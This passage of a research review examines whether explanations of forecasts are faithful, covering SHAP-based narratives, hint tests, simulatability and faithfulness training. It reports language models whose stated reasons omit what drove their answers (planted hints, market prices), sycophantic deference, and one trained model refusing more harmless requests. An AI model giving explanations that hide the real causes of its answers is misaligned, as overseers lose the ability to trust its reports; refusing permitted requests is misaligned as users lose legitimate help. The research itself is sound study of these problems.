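*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) measured how common such errors were in 100 narratives about predictions of exam results, credit risk, diabetes, strokes and football awards. Each narrative covered the four inputs with the largest SHAP scores. A language model extracted each input's rank, its sign, and its value if the text gave one (for example, that a student had failed five courses). A simple program then compared these facts with the original table.

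By this test, 31 of the 100 narratives had at least one error. The ranks were right 90% of the time, the signs 96% and the values 99%. He and Martens had generated four batches and started with the worst to leave room for improvement, so that language model's usual error rate would be lower.

They then had language models revise the narratives to correct the errors found. In the best of their main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did both the checking and the rewriting. It initially counted 30 faulty narratives instead of 31 because the extraction varies slightly between runs. After one revision 6 remained, and after two, 3. When five language models voted on what each narrative meant, 1 remained.

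He and Martens sorted the errors by cause:

- **Confusing feedback.** The writer learned that a value was wrong but not what it should be, or received an instruction that it had already followed.
- **Misreading.** The checker reported an error in a narrative that was arguably correct, often because words such as "slightly" and "minor" left the ranking unclear.
- **A surprising score.** The writer replaced the score with common sense.
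- **Advice about style.** A suggestion to improve the flow of the text changed its meaning.
- **No identifiable cause.** The writer had the right information and still made a mistake.

Surprising scores are the most useful ones for finding faults in a forecasting model. In one case, a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing an exam, but the narrative listed it as a disadvantage, as most people would expect. A writer who made the same mistake with the dengue table might report a more plausible effect for late clinic returns, hiding the strangest thing the model had learned. Revision corrected most errors of this kind, but only because the checker had the original scores.

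Advice about style reduced accuracy the most. When He and Martens added a language model to make the narratives more coherent, 28 of the 100 were still faulty after two revisions, compared with 9 for the same system without it. This model often advised grouping the favourable factors together, which put them in the wrong order of importance. Cedro and Martens ask for continuity and connection, but pursuing them here made the text less accurate.

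The adviser also invented explanations. One student had no absences, which had slightly lowered the predicted chance of passing. The adviser proposed adding that the model "associates zero absences with other unmeasured risk factors". No score supports this claim about how the model works, but the sentence would pass the check because it gives the correct sign and number of absences.

The study therefore tests only part of the match between the text and the scores, leaving out the size of each contribution except where the wording affects the ranking. It also extracts the general assumptions behind each part of a story in a checkable form but does not check them. And it assumes that SHAP describes the forecasting model faithfully. A narrative that He and Martens count as "100% faithful" could still be wrong about both the model and the world.

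### High marks without any scores

If a story depends on the attribution scores, leaving them out should make it much worse. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From XAI to Stories* on forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. They generated 660 explanations, varying the forecasting model, the language model that wrote the text, the prompt, and whether the language model received SHAP scores, LIME scores or no scores. The language model always received the forecast, the input values and the forecasting model's average error.

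Two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated the explanations from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for three machine-learning models:

| Criterion | No scores supplied | LIME scores supplied | SHAP scores supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.49 | 4.57 | 4.53 |
| Relevance to lay readers | 4.31 | 4.31 | 4.32 |
| Relevance to experts | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.97 |
| Helpfulness | 4.38 | 4.31 | 4.30 |
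| Average of the four | 4.24 | 4.28 | 4.28 |

The attribution scores made a statistically significant difference only to the stories' relevance for experts, and that difference was small. Without the scores, the writer could only guess which inputs had driven the forecast, but its stories were rated almost as highly.

The high accuracy ratings do not mean that the guesses were right, because Lukassen and colleagues told the judges to compare each explanation only with the information the writer had received, and not to penalise it for missing information. When the writer had no scores, the judges could not check claims about what drove the forecast. When the writer did have scores, the judges checked the text against them, but nobody checked the scores against the forecasting model. A comparison between the drivers named in the stories written without scores and the SHAP results for the same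 forecasts would have been informative.

The choice of language model to write the explanations mattered much more. Explanations by DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.66, those by GPT-4o 4.29 and those by the much smaller Llama-3-8B 3.90. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the judges, and language models tend to rate their own writing higher. Averaging its ratings with GPT-4's reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Newer language models would probably write better explanations, but without the attribution scores those explanations would also be guesses.

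The team also included SARIMAX, a conventional statistical model whose coefficients people can read. The language model that wrote the explanations received a full table of these coefficients, but its explanations averaged only 4.10, compared with 4.39 for a tree-based model explained without attribution scores. This slightly complicates the case for models that a statistician can read, because a language model may not be able to explain them well to a householder, or another language model may not rate the explanation highly.

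The study's printed example shows how a story can match its scores and still mislead. The forecast was 175 kilowatt-hours (kWh), about 23 above the baseline of 152. The prompt listed SHAP scores for five inputs:

| Input | Contribution (kWh) |
|---|---|
| Use one week ago | +12.34 |
| Use two weeks ago | −5.21 |
| Use three weeks ago | +3.45 |
| Week of the year | −8.12 |
| Public holidays | +2.89 |

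These add up to only 5.35. SHAP scores have to add up to the full difference from the baseline, so the other 18 kWh must come from the four earlier weeks that the model also used but the prompt left out. The explanation nevertheless calls last week's use the strongest factor. One of the missing weeks may have contributed more, and a comparison with the listed scores could not reveal it. (The example may be only an illustration, since its inputs match none of the three weeks in the study.)

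The explanation also suggests that autumn weather may reduce the need for heating or cooling, and that people spend more time at home on holidays. The forecasting model received a week number and a count of holidays, but no data on the weather or on who was at home.

### Describing a weather map

Several times a day, local offices of the US National Weather Service publish a discussion of the weather they expect and the large-scale patterns behind it. *SynopticBench* (Higgins, Mamalakis and Agarwal, 2026) pairs 1,367,041 of these discussions, from 117 offices, with forecasts from the Global Forecast System, NOAA's physics-based simulation. The paper uses these pairs to test language models that can read images. Each model received a map of the forecast for the next two days, showing temperature, wind and the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, and wrote a discussion for one office.

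Researchers usually grade such texts by their similarity to a human-written reference, but this can miss serious errors. For a forecast, "it's not enough for the language to sound plausible", as Timothy Higgins says in UVA Research News' *Can AI Explain the Weather?* (2026). In one case, the forecast for Columbia, South Carolina, showed a ridge, an area of high pressure, but the language model described a trough, an area of low pressure, over the southeastern United States. It also mentioned an inch of snow, which the map could not have shown. The usual similarity measures did not clearly separate this text from one that correctly placed a ridge over Arizona.

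The team's own measure, SPACE, looks for each pressure system that a text mentions and the place it is linked to:

SPACE = match × coverage

Coverage is the share of the pressure systems in the two texts that the program can pair up by location. The match is 1 if the paired systems have the same balance of highs and lows in both texts, and falls towards 0 the more the balance differs. In one example, half of the systems could be paired and all of those were highs, so the match was 1, the coverage was 0.5 and the score was 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The text about South Carolina scored 0. The imaginary snow in it did not lower the score, because SPACE examines one kind of weather at a time.

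For comparison, the team used a "climatology" that ignores the forecast. It takes a real discussion that the same office published in the same month of an earlier year, chosen at random. These are some of the scores for pressure systems:

| Source of the text | One office at a time | All offices together |
|---|---|---|
| Old discussion from the same office and month | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.20 | 0.67 |
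| Qwen2.5-VL, trained further on the discussions | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| LLaMA 3.2, without further training | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| LLaMA 3.2, without the map | 0.17 | 0.57 |

No language model beat the old discussions when the team pooled the texts from all the offices. This is partly because a pooled set mentions highs and lows almost everywhere, so describing typical weather for the month already scores fairly well. For individual offices, where a text has to identify the system that matters locally, all four models with further training did better than the old discussions. Some also did better on warm and cold fronts across the whole country. The further training evidently helped, but not enough for the models to describe the national pattern of highs and lows reliably.

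LLaMA's results show that, as with the electricity forecasts, a text can score fairly well without using the information it is supposed to convey. For individual offices, the trained LLaMA scored higher without the map than the untrained version did with it.

Higgins and colleagues test whether a text describes the forecast correctly, not whether it explains why the forecasting model made it. The language model sees only the forecast, and its text is compared with what a meteorologist wrote about the same weather. A discussion might explain that a ridge will keep South Carolina warm, which is a claim about the atmosphere and can be correct whichever model predicted the ridge. If GraphCast had produced the same map as NOAA's simulation, the ideal discussion would have been identical, even though the two models produce their forecasts in different ways.

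## Reasons given by language models that forecast

When a language model makes the forecast itself, as one did for the invented dengue outbreak, there are no attribution scores to compare its reasons with. Researchers have to change the input, rerun the model, and check whether its answers match what its reasons imply.

### How a model produces the number and the reasons

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark called Prophet Arena, which uses a typical arrangement. A search program collects news reports about a coming event, and the model's prompt includes these reports and the latest price from a prediction market. People in this market trade contracts that pay $1 if the event happens, so a price of 64 cents implies a probability of about 0.64. The model returns a probability and a short rationale.

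A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, so this reasoning can affect the forecast. But the articles and the price in the prompt can also affect the forecast without passing through the reasoning. The prompt may even fix the answer before the reasoning starts.

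*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a 32-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events gives the same answer without reasoning first. An empty block inserted where the reasoning would normally go forced the model to answer at once. This immediate answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer for 67% of questions on the main test set, and for 64% and 56% on two sets of less familiar questions. The model also stated nearly the same confidence either way. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main set, and when the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time.

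The written reasons could still be accurate in these cases, because the model may have used the same facts without writing them down. But the written steps were usually not needed to reach the answer, so a reader can't assume that they produced it.

### Removing an article and a market price

Suppose someone asks in August whether a hurricane will make landfall in Florida before October. The example is invented. The prompt contains several news articles and a market price of 0.64. The model answers 0.62 and explains:

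> Water in the Gulf is unusually warm, according to a report published this week. Warm water fuels hurricanes, so a landfall is more likely than not.

An analyst deletes one item at a time and reruns the model:

| Prompt | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.62 |
| Without the article on warm water | 0.61 |
| Without the market price | 0.35 |

The market price moved the forecast by 0.27 but does not appear in the rationale, while the article cited there moved it by 0.01. The rationale may still be right about hurricanes, since warm water does fuel them and the traders may have read the same report, but it does not explain the model's forecast well. If a false rumour pushed the market price down, the forecast would probably fall too, even though the water was just as warm.

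Deleting one item can understate its influence. If a second article also reports the warm water, the model still has the information, so the analyst needs to delete both. The price may also make the article redundant. The forecast is 0.35 with the article alone. If it were 0.20 with neither the article nor the price, the article would add 0.15 when the price is absent. The table therefore shows what each item contributed to this forecast, given everything else in the prompt.

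The analyst also has to allow for chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, ran the same forecasting system twice on 500 questions with different random seeds. The two probabilities differed by 0.06 on average, and 12% of forecasts crossed 0.5. If such differences follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.075. When the analyst averages n runs of each prompt, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 0.075/√n. For a true difference d to be twice that size, the analyst needs

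n = (2 × 0.075 / d)²

runs of each prompt. That is 225 runs for a difference of 0.01 and 9 for a difference of 0.05. A difference of 0.27 would stand out in a single pair of runs.

Some questions produce much noisier forecasts than others, so ten runs of each prompt would be a sensible minimum. If the averages matched those in the table, the effect of the price would be between about 0.22 and 0.32, and the effect of the article between −0.04 and 0.06. The analyst could then say that the price mattered far more than the article, but could not rule out that the article had some effect.

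### Planted hints

The market price suggests an answer, much as a hint does. Researchers have tested explanations for years by planting hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that favours one option, and select the cases in which the answer switches to that option. The hint evidently caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it. Turpin and colleagues used this method in 2023 with hints such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models followed the hints but did not mention them in their reasoning.

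In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length, as Young (2026) describes in *Lie to Me*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young then gave the same kinds of hint to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. Their acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

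In a keyword count, Young also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. A short rationale attached to a forecast is more like the final answer. The exact percentages are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A hint test covers only influences that the researcher planted, and only the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) add in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such hints change newer models' answers less often, which leaves fewer cases to study. Even if no planted hint changes a model's answer, the model could still rely on a market price that its explanation doesn't mention.

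### What the reasons cite and what matters

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs no planted cue and measures what the paper calls causal concept faithfulness. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as a patient's age or symptoms, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The researchers then calculate two numbers for each concept.

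The causal effect is the change in the model's answers, averaged over the altered versions of the question:

causal effect = average of Σ P′(y) × log[P′(y) / P(y)]

Here P(y) is the share of runs that give answer y to the original question, P′(y) is the share for an altered version, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The result is 0 if the answers don't change. The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence on the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two numbers across the concepts in the question. A score near 1 means the explanations mostly cite the concepts that affect the answer.

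In the hurricane example, one can treat the forecast as an answer distribution of 0.62 for yes and 0.38 for no. The causal effect is then 0.15 for the market price and 0.0002 for the article. If every rationale cites the article and none cites the price, the correlation is −1, the worst possible score. (With only two concepts it can only be 1 or −1, so a real test needs more.)

Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 medical exam questions about imaginary patients, with 50 responses to each version. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. One question described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and asked for the best long-term treatment. These are some of the results for Claude:

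| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

The concept with the largest effect never appeared in the explanations. But the scores are imprecise. The 90% interval for Claude's overall score of 0.30 runs from 0.01 to 0.59. All three models are also old, and the method can fail when concepts are correlated, as symptoms and test results often are.

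### Predicting the model from its reasons

Mayne and colleagues start from the more practical idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability.

In one of their tests, a model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. An observer, which is another language model, sees the description and the answer. It then has to predict the first model's answer for a second patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two respects, such as age and type of chest pain. The observer makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is its accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, then

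normalised simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations produce. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. A gain of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they misled the observer.

The team tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 36.5%. Averaged across models, the gain was highest for diabetes diagnosis (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit (6%).

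Between about 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observer models predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

This positive result is compatible with the hint tests because the two methods sample different cases. Hint tests select cases where something the explanation doesn't mention may have changed the answer. The simulatability gain is an average over ordinary changes, most of which may involve factors the explanation covers.

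Suppose an analyst makes 100 altered versions of hurricane prompts, 90 that change the weather reports and 10 that remove the market price. An observer predicts whether each forecast will stay above 0.5.

| Altered prompts | Right without the rationale | Right with the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| 90 with changed weather reports | 60 | 75 |
| 10 without the market price | 5 | 2 |
| All 100 | 65 | 77 |

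The gain is (0.77 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 34%, close to the best that Mayne and colleagues found. Yet the rationale makes the observer worse at predicting what happens when the price disappears. Both results would be correct, and a user can't tell from an average gain whether a particular rationale has left out the main driver.

An explanation can also help an observer without revealing anything special about the model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. The observer's gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Across five families, 88% to 95% of the gain remained. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reasons that any capable model would give for that answer. The rest is evidence that models have some information about themselves that other models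 lack.

### Reasons compared with attribution scores

The same kind of test can compare a model's own reasons with a verbal report of attribution scores. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) makes this comparison for three small models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. An attribution method altered parts of each passage to find which most influenced the answer. The researchers put the top-scoring part into a fixed sentence or had GPT-4o-mini rewrite it more fluently. An observer then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage.

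| Explanation | Improvement in exact predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| Fixed template naming the most influential sentence | 10 to 17 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | about 2 |
| Fixed template naming the most influential word | −1 to 1 |

The plain template was far more useful than the fluent rewrite. This fits the evidence from stories written from attribution scores, where the better-written ones often lost information. The template also did better than the reasons models gave after answering.

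The lead of step-by-step reasoning needs more careful interpretation, because the reasoning often restates what the passage contains, which helps with any question about it. In one case, a model's reasoning included the fact that the passage described an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The observer then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer when asked when the Eastern office was founded. Reasoning from one model also helped the observer predict other models' answers, though less. Llama 3's reasoning improved exact predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average.

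The ranking also changes with the task. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), by the same two researchers, used yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge. Reasons written after the answer helped slightly more than step-by-step reasoning, raising accuracy by 31.5 points rather than 30.2 with the weaker of two observer models, and by 15.6 rather than 14.9 with the stronger one. People also predicted the model better when they saw its explanations.

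Neither study involves forecasts, which require weighing conflicting evidence rather than finding an answer in a passage. A direct comparison would give observers either the rationale for a hurricane forecast or a sentence such as "Removing the market price lowers the forecast by 0.27", then ask them to predict the forecast after the price changes. The rationale is unlikely to lead to better predictions in that example, because it never mentions the price.

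### Grading the rationales of event forecasters

The large forecasting benchmarks collect thousands of rationales, but they mostly examine the text. In Prophet Arena, a language model grades each rationale from 1 to 5 on its choice of sources, use of evidence, synthesis, treatment of uncertainty, and fit between reasoning and forecast. GPT-5 averaged 3.88 and Llama 4 Scout 2.68. Human graders broadly agreed with the model's grades on 170 forecasts. The rationale about warm water could earn a good grade for fit, because it argues for a probability somewhat above a half and the forecast is 0.62. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) concludes that grading can't establish faithfulness, because a correct and complete rationale may not have caused the answer.

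Yang and colleagues also compared forecasts made with and without news and market data. On 100 events, models given market data alone were, on average, only slightly less accurate than models also given the news. It is therefore quite plausible that a forecast could depend mainly on the market price, but a comparison of average accuracy doesn't show what influenced any single forecast.

Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*, labelled the evidence mentioned in 1,456 rationales for 2026 World Cup matches. When models could search the web, their rationales mentioned recent form 68 percentage points more often, betting odds 60 points more often, and injuries or line-ups 53 points more often. Their forecasts improved by only about 4% on the Brier score, a measure of squared error. Models searched for only 84.5% of the forecasts in which they could. The labels can't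 show whether a model used the injury news or copied the odds and mentioned the injuries without using them.

### Deleting the evidence

Sarfati and colleagues ran the test closest to the one in the hurricane example. They took 354 forecasting questions with news articles attached and removed one article at a time, which gave 1,303 comparisons. They used an 8-billion-parameter model as the forecaster and averaged three runs of each prompt. They also measured how much the wording of the reasoning changed, beyond the variation between runs of the same prompt.

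Removing an article shifted the stated probability by more than 0.05 in 460 cases. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. Across all comparisons, the size of the shift in the forecast correlated only weakly with the change in the reasoning (rank correlation 0.215).

Chance may account for part of the 23%. At the noise level that Lu and Zhang measured, removing an irrelevant article would still appear to shift the forecast by more than 0.05 about a quarter of the time, even after averaging three runs. In the experiment, 35% of removals passed that threshold. If many of those shifts were random, there was no real influence in those cases for the reasoning to reflect. This comparison is rough because the two forecasting systems differ, but more runs per prompt would make the result much more reliable. The measure of wording is also crude, since reasoning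 can keep most of its words and still reverse its conclusion.

The team then added a misleading article to each of 489 prompts. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it in 81.2% of cases, mentioned the article but didn't adopt its evidence in 14.7%, and adopted the evidence without mentioning it in only 2.5%. So this model usually discloses a striking new article, even though its reasoning tracks the ordinary articles poorly. The forecasts were still misled, because the model treated almost any plausible article as strong evidence.

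Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether its answer will prove right. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of the 107 silent cases. Such a probe could warn a user that something has changed, but it doesn't identify the article responsible.

### Half-remembered facts

A model's forecast may depend on factors that are not in the prompt, such as memories of similar past events from its training data. These memories are often wrong, and Yang and colleagues found that models recalled weather events particularly badly. On questions such as the highest temperature in Miami on a given day in 2023, some models claimed to remember the event and were wrong almost every time.

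In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) looked for a link between such errors and bad forecasts. They asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to recall the outcomes of past prediction-market questions in nine fields, including climate. For each new forecast, they found the ten most similar past questions and checked how well the model had recalled their outcomes.

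Forecasts were worse when the model had confidently misremembered more of the ten similar events. Compared with a partly correct memory, each wrong memory was associated with an increase of about 0.02 in the squared error, and each missing memory with an increase of only about 0.007. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrelated past questions.

This is an association, and gaps in the training data could cause both the false memories and the bad forecasts. The researchers also asked each question only once. To test whether a false memory drives a forecast, they could put the correct fact in the prompt and see whether the forecast changes. If it does and the original rationale never mentioned the memory, the rationale left out a cause of the forecast that deleting articles would not reveal.

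### Health and climate

In health, the direct tests concern individual patients and clinical trials. *TRIAGE* (2026) presents a system that predicts a patient's risk from irregular hospital measurements and writes a rationale. For 1,000 patients, the researchers erased the measurements that the rationale cited and reran the model. As a control, they erased the same number of measurements at random, which hardly changed the predictions. The predictions changed more and more as cited measurements were erased, until they matched the originals less often than chance. The cited measurements evidently drove the predictions, so rationales can pass this kind of test.

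*SAE-Audit* (2026) reports a less favourable result for forecasts of whether clinical trials will be completed. It uses two measures:

comprehensiveness = average of |f(x) − f(x without the cited passages)|

sufficiency = average of |f(x) − f(the cited passages alone)|

Here f(x) is the forecast from the full trial plan x. If the cited passages drive the forecast, the first number should be larger, and the second smaller, than for random passages of the same length. On 250 trial plans, the rationales of two language models were less faithful than the explanations from a simpler, readable model built on sparse-autoencoder features. Between 16% and 19% of the language models' supposed quotations did not appear in the plans.

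There seems to be no published test of this kind for forecasts of disease across a population. The removal tests by Chae and colleagues come closest, but they don't show whether the notes for a given week identify what changed that week's forecast. The evidence for weather and climate is also limited. Some of the event-forecasting studies include weather or climate questions, but none of those described here reports how removing the cited evidence affects a weather forecast.

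## Training models to explain themselves

If a language model leaves the market price out of the reasons it gives, its training may never have rewarded including it. Developers can change this by training the model on its explanations as well as its answers, but what it learns will depend on which explanations they reward.

### Three possible rewards

In the invented hurricane example, the model predicts a 0.62 chance of landfall, mostly because of the market price. Without the price, it would predict 0.35. Suppose the model can give one of two rationales, "The Gulf is unusually warm" or "I stayed close to the market price", and a hurricane then makes landfall. The readers' marks below are also invented.

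| What developers reward | "The Gulf is unusually warm" | "I stayed close to the market price" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the forecast (squared error) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Readers' approval (out of 5) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| An observer's prediction of the forecast without the price | About 0.6, which is wrong | Much lower, which is right |

Rewarding accuracy favours neither rationale, and rewarding approval favours the false one. Only the last reward favours the rationale that names the real driver.

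Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, used accuracy. They trained the language model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events from Polymarket, a prediction market. At several dates before each outcome, the model searches news published up to that date, reads some of it and gives a probability for every possible outcome. Its reward is

reward = −Σ (pₖ − yₖ)² − penalties for badly formatted output

Here pₖ is the probability of outcome k, and yₖ is 1 if k happened and 0 if it did not. On 230 later events, the average squared error fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and the outcome rated most likely happened 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%.

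This reward doesn't depend on whether the model's reasons are true. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, the trained model's error was about 0.06 lower than the untrained model's when both read the same articles, while its better choice of articles lowered the error by only 0.01 to 0.02. Even with no articles, the trained model's error was 0.035 lower. Some of the improvement therefore came from better probabilities in general, and a rationale that attributed it to the news would be wrong. Rewarding accuracy may still encourage sound reasoning where the model needs it to forecast well, but it doesn't encourage the model to mention everything that affected its forecast.

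MARIO, a system that Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) criticise in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, clearly shows the danger of rewarding explanations for winning approval. It rewards a rationale for leading a separate judge model to the known correct answer. The highest-scoring rationale is then the strongest argument for that answer, regardless of how the model reached it. Human raters who see only a forecast and its rationale create the same incentive. Rewarding approval need not always do harm, and Cheah and colleagues cite a study in which training on human feedback improved faithfulness in some settings. But raters can't reliably reward faithfulness unless they also see how the forecast changes when its inputs change.

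The prediction test can also reward a false explanation. If developers remove both the article on warm water and the market price, the forecast falls sharply. An observer who believed the false story about the Gulf would have predicted that fall, so the model is rewarded for the story. The test works only if some changes alter one possible cause without the other.

### Reasons that help an observer predict

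Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned counterfactual simulatability into a reward. Their method has five steps:

1. **Make pairs of questions.** In one version, they add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and pair it with the same question without the hint.
2. **Run the model on both.**
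3. **Test the reasoning.** Another language model, the observer, reads the hinted question, the model's reasoning and its answer. It then predicts the model's answer without the hint. If it predicts correctly, the reasoning counts as faithful.
4. **Rewrite the failures.** The model rewrites its own unfaithful reasoning, up to ten times, until the observer predicts correctly.
5. **Train.** Training makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. The process then repeats from step 2, for up to six rounds.

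In one question, a woman said she had eaten her husband's last donut and didn't think it was a big deal. Before training, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, agreed with her, saying the offence was minor. After training, it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally call it unacceptable, but that it would adjust its answer to match her view. The model was as deferential as before, but it now disclosed this, which is all the method aims for.

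Hase and Potts scored the observer by combining two rates, the share of hint-driven answers it caught and the share of other answers it correctly cleared:

score = √(share caught × share cleared)

Training raised this score by 35 points in the main result. On logic problems, the share caught rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. Just telling a model to explain itself faithfully worked much less well.

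The gain was only about 2 points when a language model changed the questions in more general ways, for example by replacing "most" with "least". On two of the four main datasets, this small gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, even for an observer that never saw the reasoning. There was no gain on a fifth dataset.

A forecast is more like the general questions, because any of a dozen articles might have moved it. A planted hint is one obvious candidate, so the model only has to learn when to admit that it mattered. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between the two versions, so training on hints may not help much with ordinary evidence.

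The score also rose less for hints against an option (from 53 to 57) than for hints in favour (from 34 to 72). This matters for hurricane forecasts, which often depend on evidence against landfall, such as winds that would steer the storm out to sea.

### Mentioning a factor only if it mattered

Cheah and colleagues reward disclosure more directly. They add a word or phrase to a question, then check whether it changed the model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentions it. In their example, the model has to say why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Suppose it answers "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. A faithful explanation of the new answer has to mention the secrecy.

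| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits the word |
|---|---|---|
| The word changed the answer | Reward 1 | Reward 0 |
| The word did not change the answer | Reward 0 | Reward 1 |

The training data contain equal numbers of both kinds of case, so a model that always or never mentions the added word gets only half the possible reward.

For random added words, the correlation between whether a word influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it rose to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B. A model could reach 0.54 by mentioning 77% of the words that mattered and 23% of those that didn't. This is a real improvement, but the explanations would still often mention words that had no effect and leave out words that did.

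The team also trained models only to answer yes or no when asked whether the word had changed their answer. These models learned the task about as well, but their explanations often still described the word as having no effect, so being able to detect an influence evidently does not mean a model will disclose it.

Cheah and colleagues labelled which words mattered only once, using the model as it was before training, but training can change the model's answers. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from answers shifting towards the old labels. In that case, the explanations would look more faithful partly because the model's behaviour had changed.

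### Does the explanation move, or the behaviour?

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, let developers choose. In one conversation they ask a model to describe how it behaves, and in another they observe what it does. A scoring function measures how well the two agree, and training minimises

loss = λ × (behaviour loss) + (1 − λ) × (explanation loss)

When λ is 0, training changes the explanation to fit the behaviour. When λ is 1, it changes the behaviour to fit the explanation.

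Their first experiment is close to forecasting because both the behaviour and the explanation involve probabilities. A model learned to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads. For half the coins, it also learned to state that chance. For the rest, its flips fitted the coins' chances, but it stated those chances inaccurately. Pres and colleagues then rewarded it for stating chances that fitted its own flips. On ten coins left out of this training, the match between the stated chances and the model's own flips (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64. The match with the coins' true chances ended at 0.63. The model had never seen the correct chances for the coins in this stage of training.

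The second experiment concerned which requests Llama 3.1 8B would refuse. Explanation training raised the normalised simulatability gain, the measure that Mayne and colleagues used, from −0.09 to 0.81. Behaviour training cut the success rate of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but the gain was −0.29, which means the explanations misled observers. An equal mix of the two kinds of training produced a gain of 0.66 and a success rate of 3.5%.

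Developers may want to change a chatbot's behaviour to match its stated safety rules. A forecast is different because it can be checked against what happens. Suppose a dengue model predicts 450 cases and explains this by rain and warmth, although late clinic returns added 70 cases to the forecast. Explanation training would add the late returns to the explanation and leave the forecast at 450, whereas behaviour training would keep the explanation and lower the forecast to 380. If 450 people then fell ill, behaviour training would have made the explanation faithful but the forecast wrong.

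The second change would sometimes be an improvement. If clinics are about to switch to automatic reporting, delays in their reports will soon stop tracking the outbreak, and a model that ignores those delays will be safer. But developers can't tell whether the change is an improvement just by checking that the model's explanation matches its behaviour.

Pres and colleagues warn that their method may discourage strategies that work but are hard to put into words. They found little loss of general knowledge, though after behaviour training the model refused 10% of harmless requests instead of 1%. A weather model could lose more if it relies on features that have no meteorological name. Gu and Last found one such feature in GraphCast, which is tied to the model's mesh. Training GraphCast to behave consistently with purely meteorological explanations could weaken such features.

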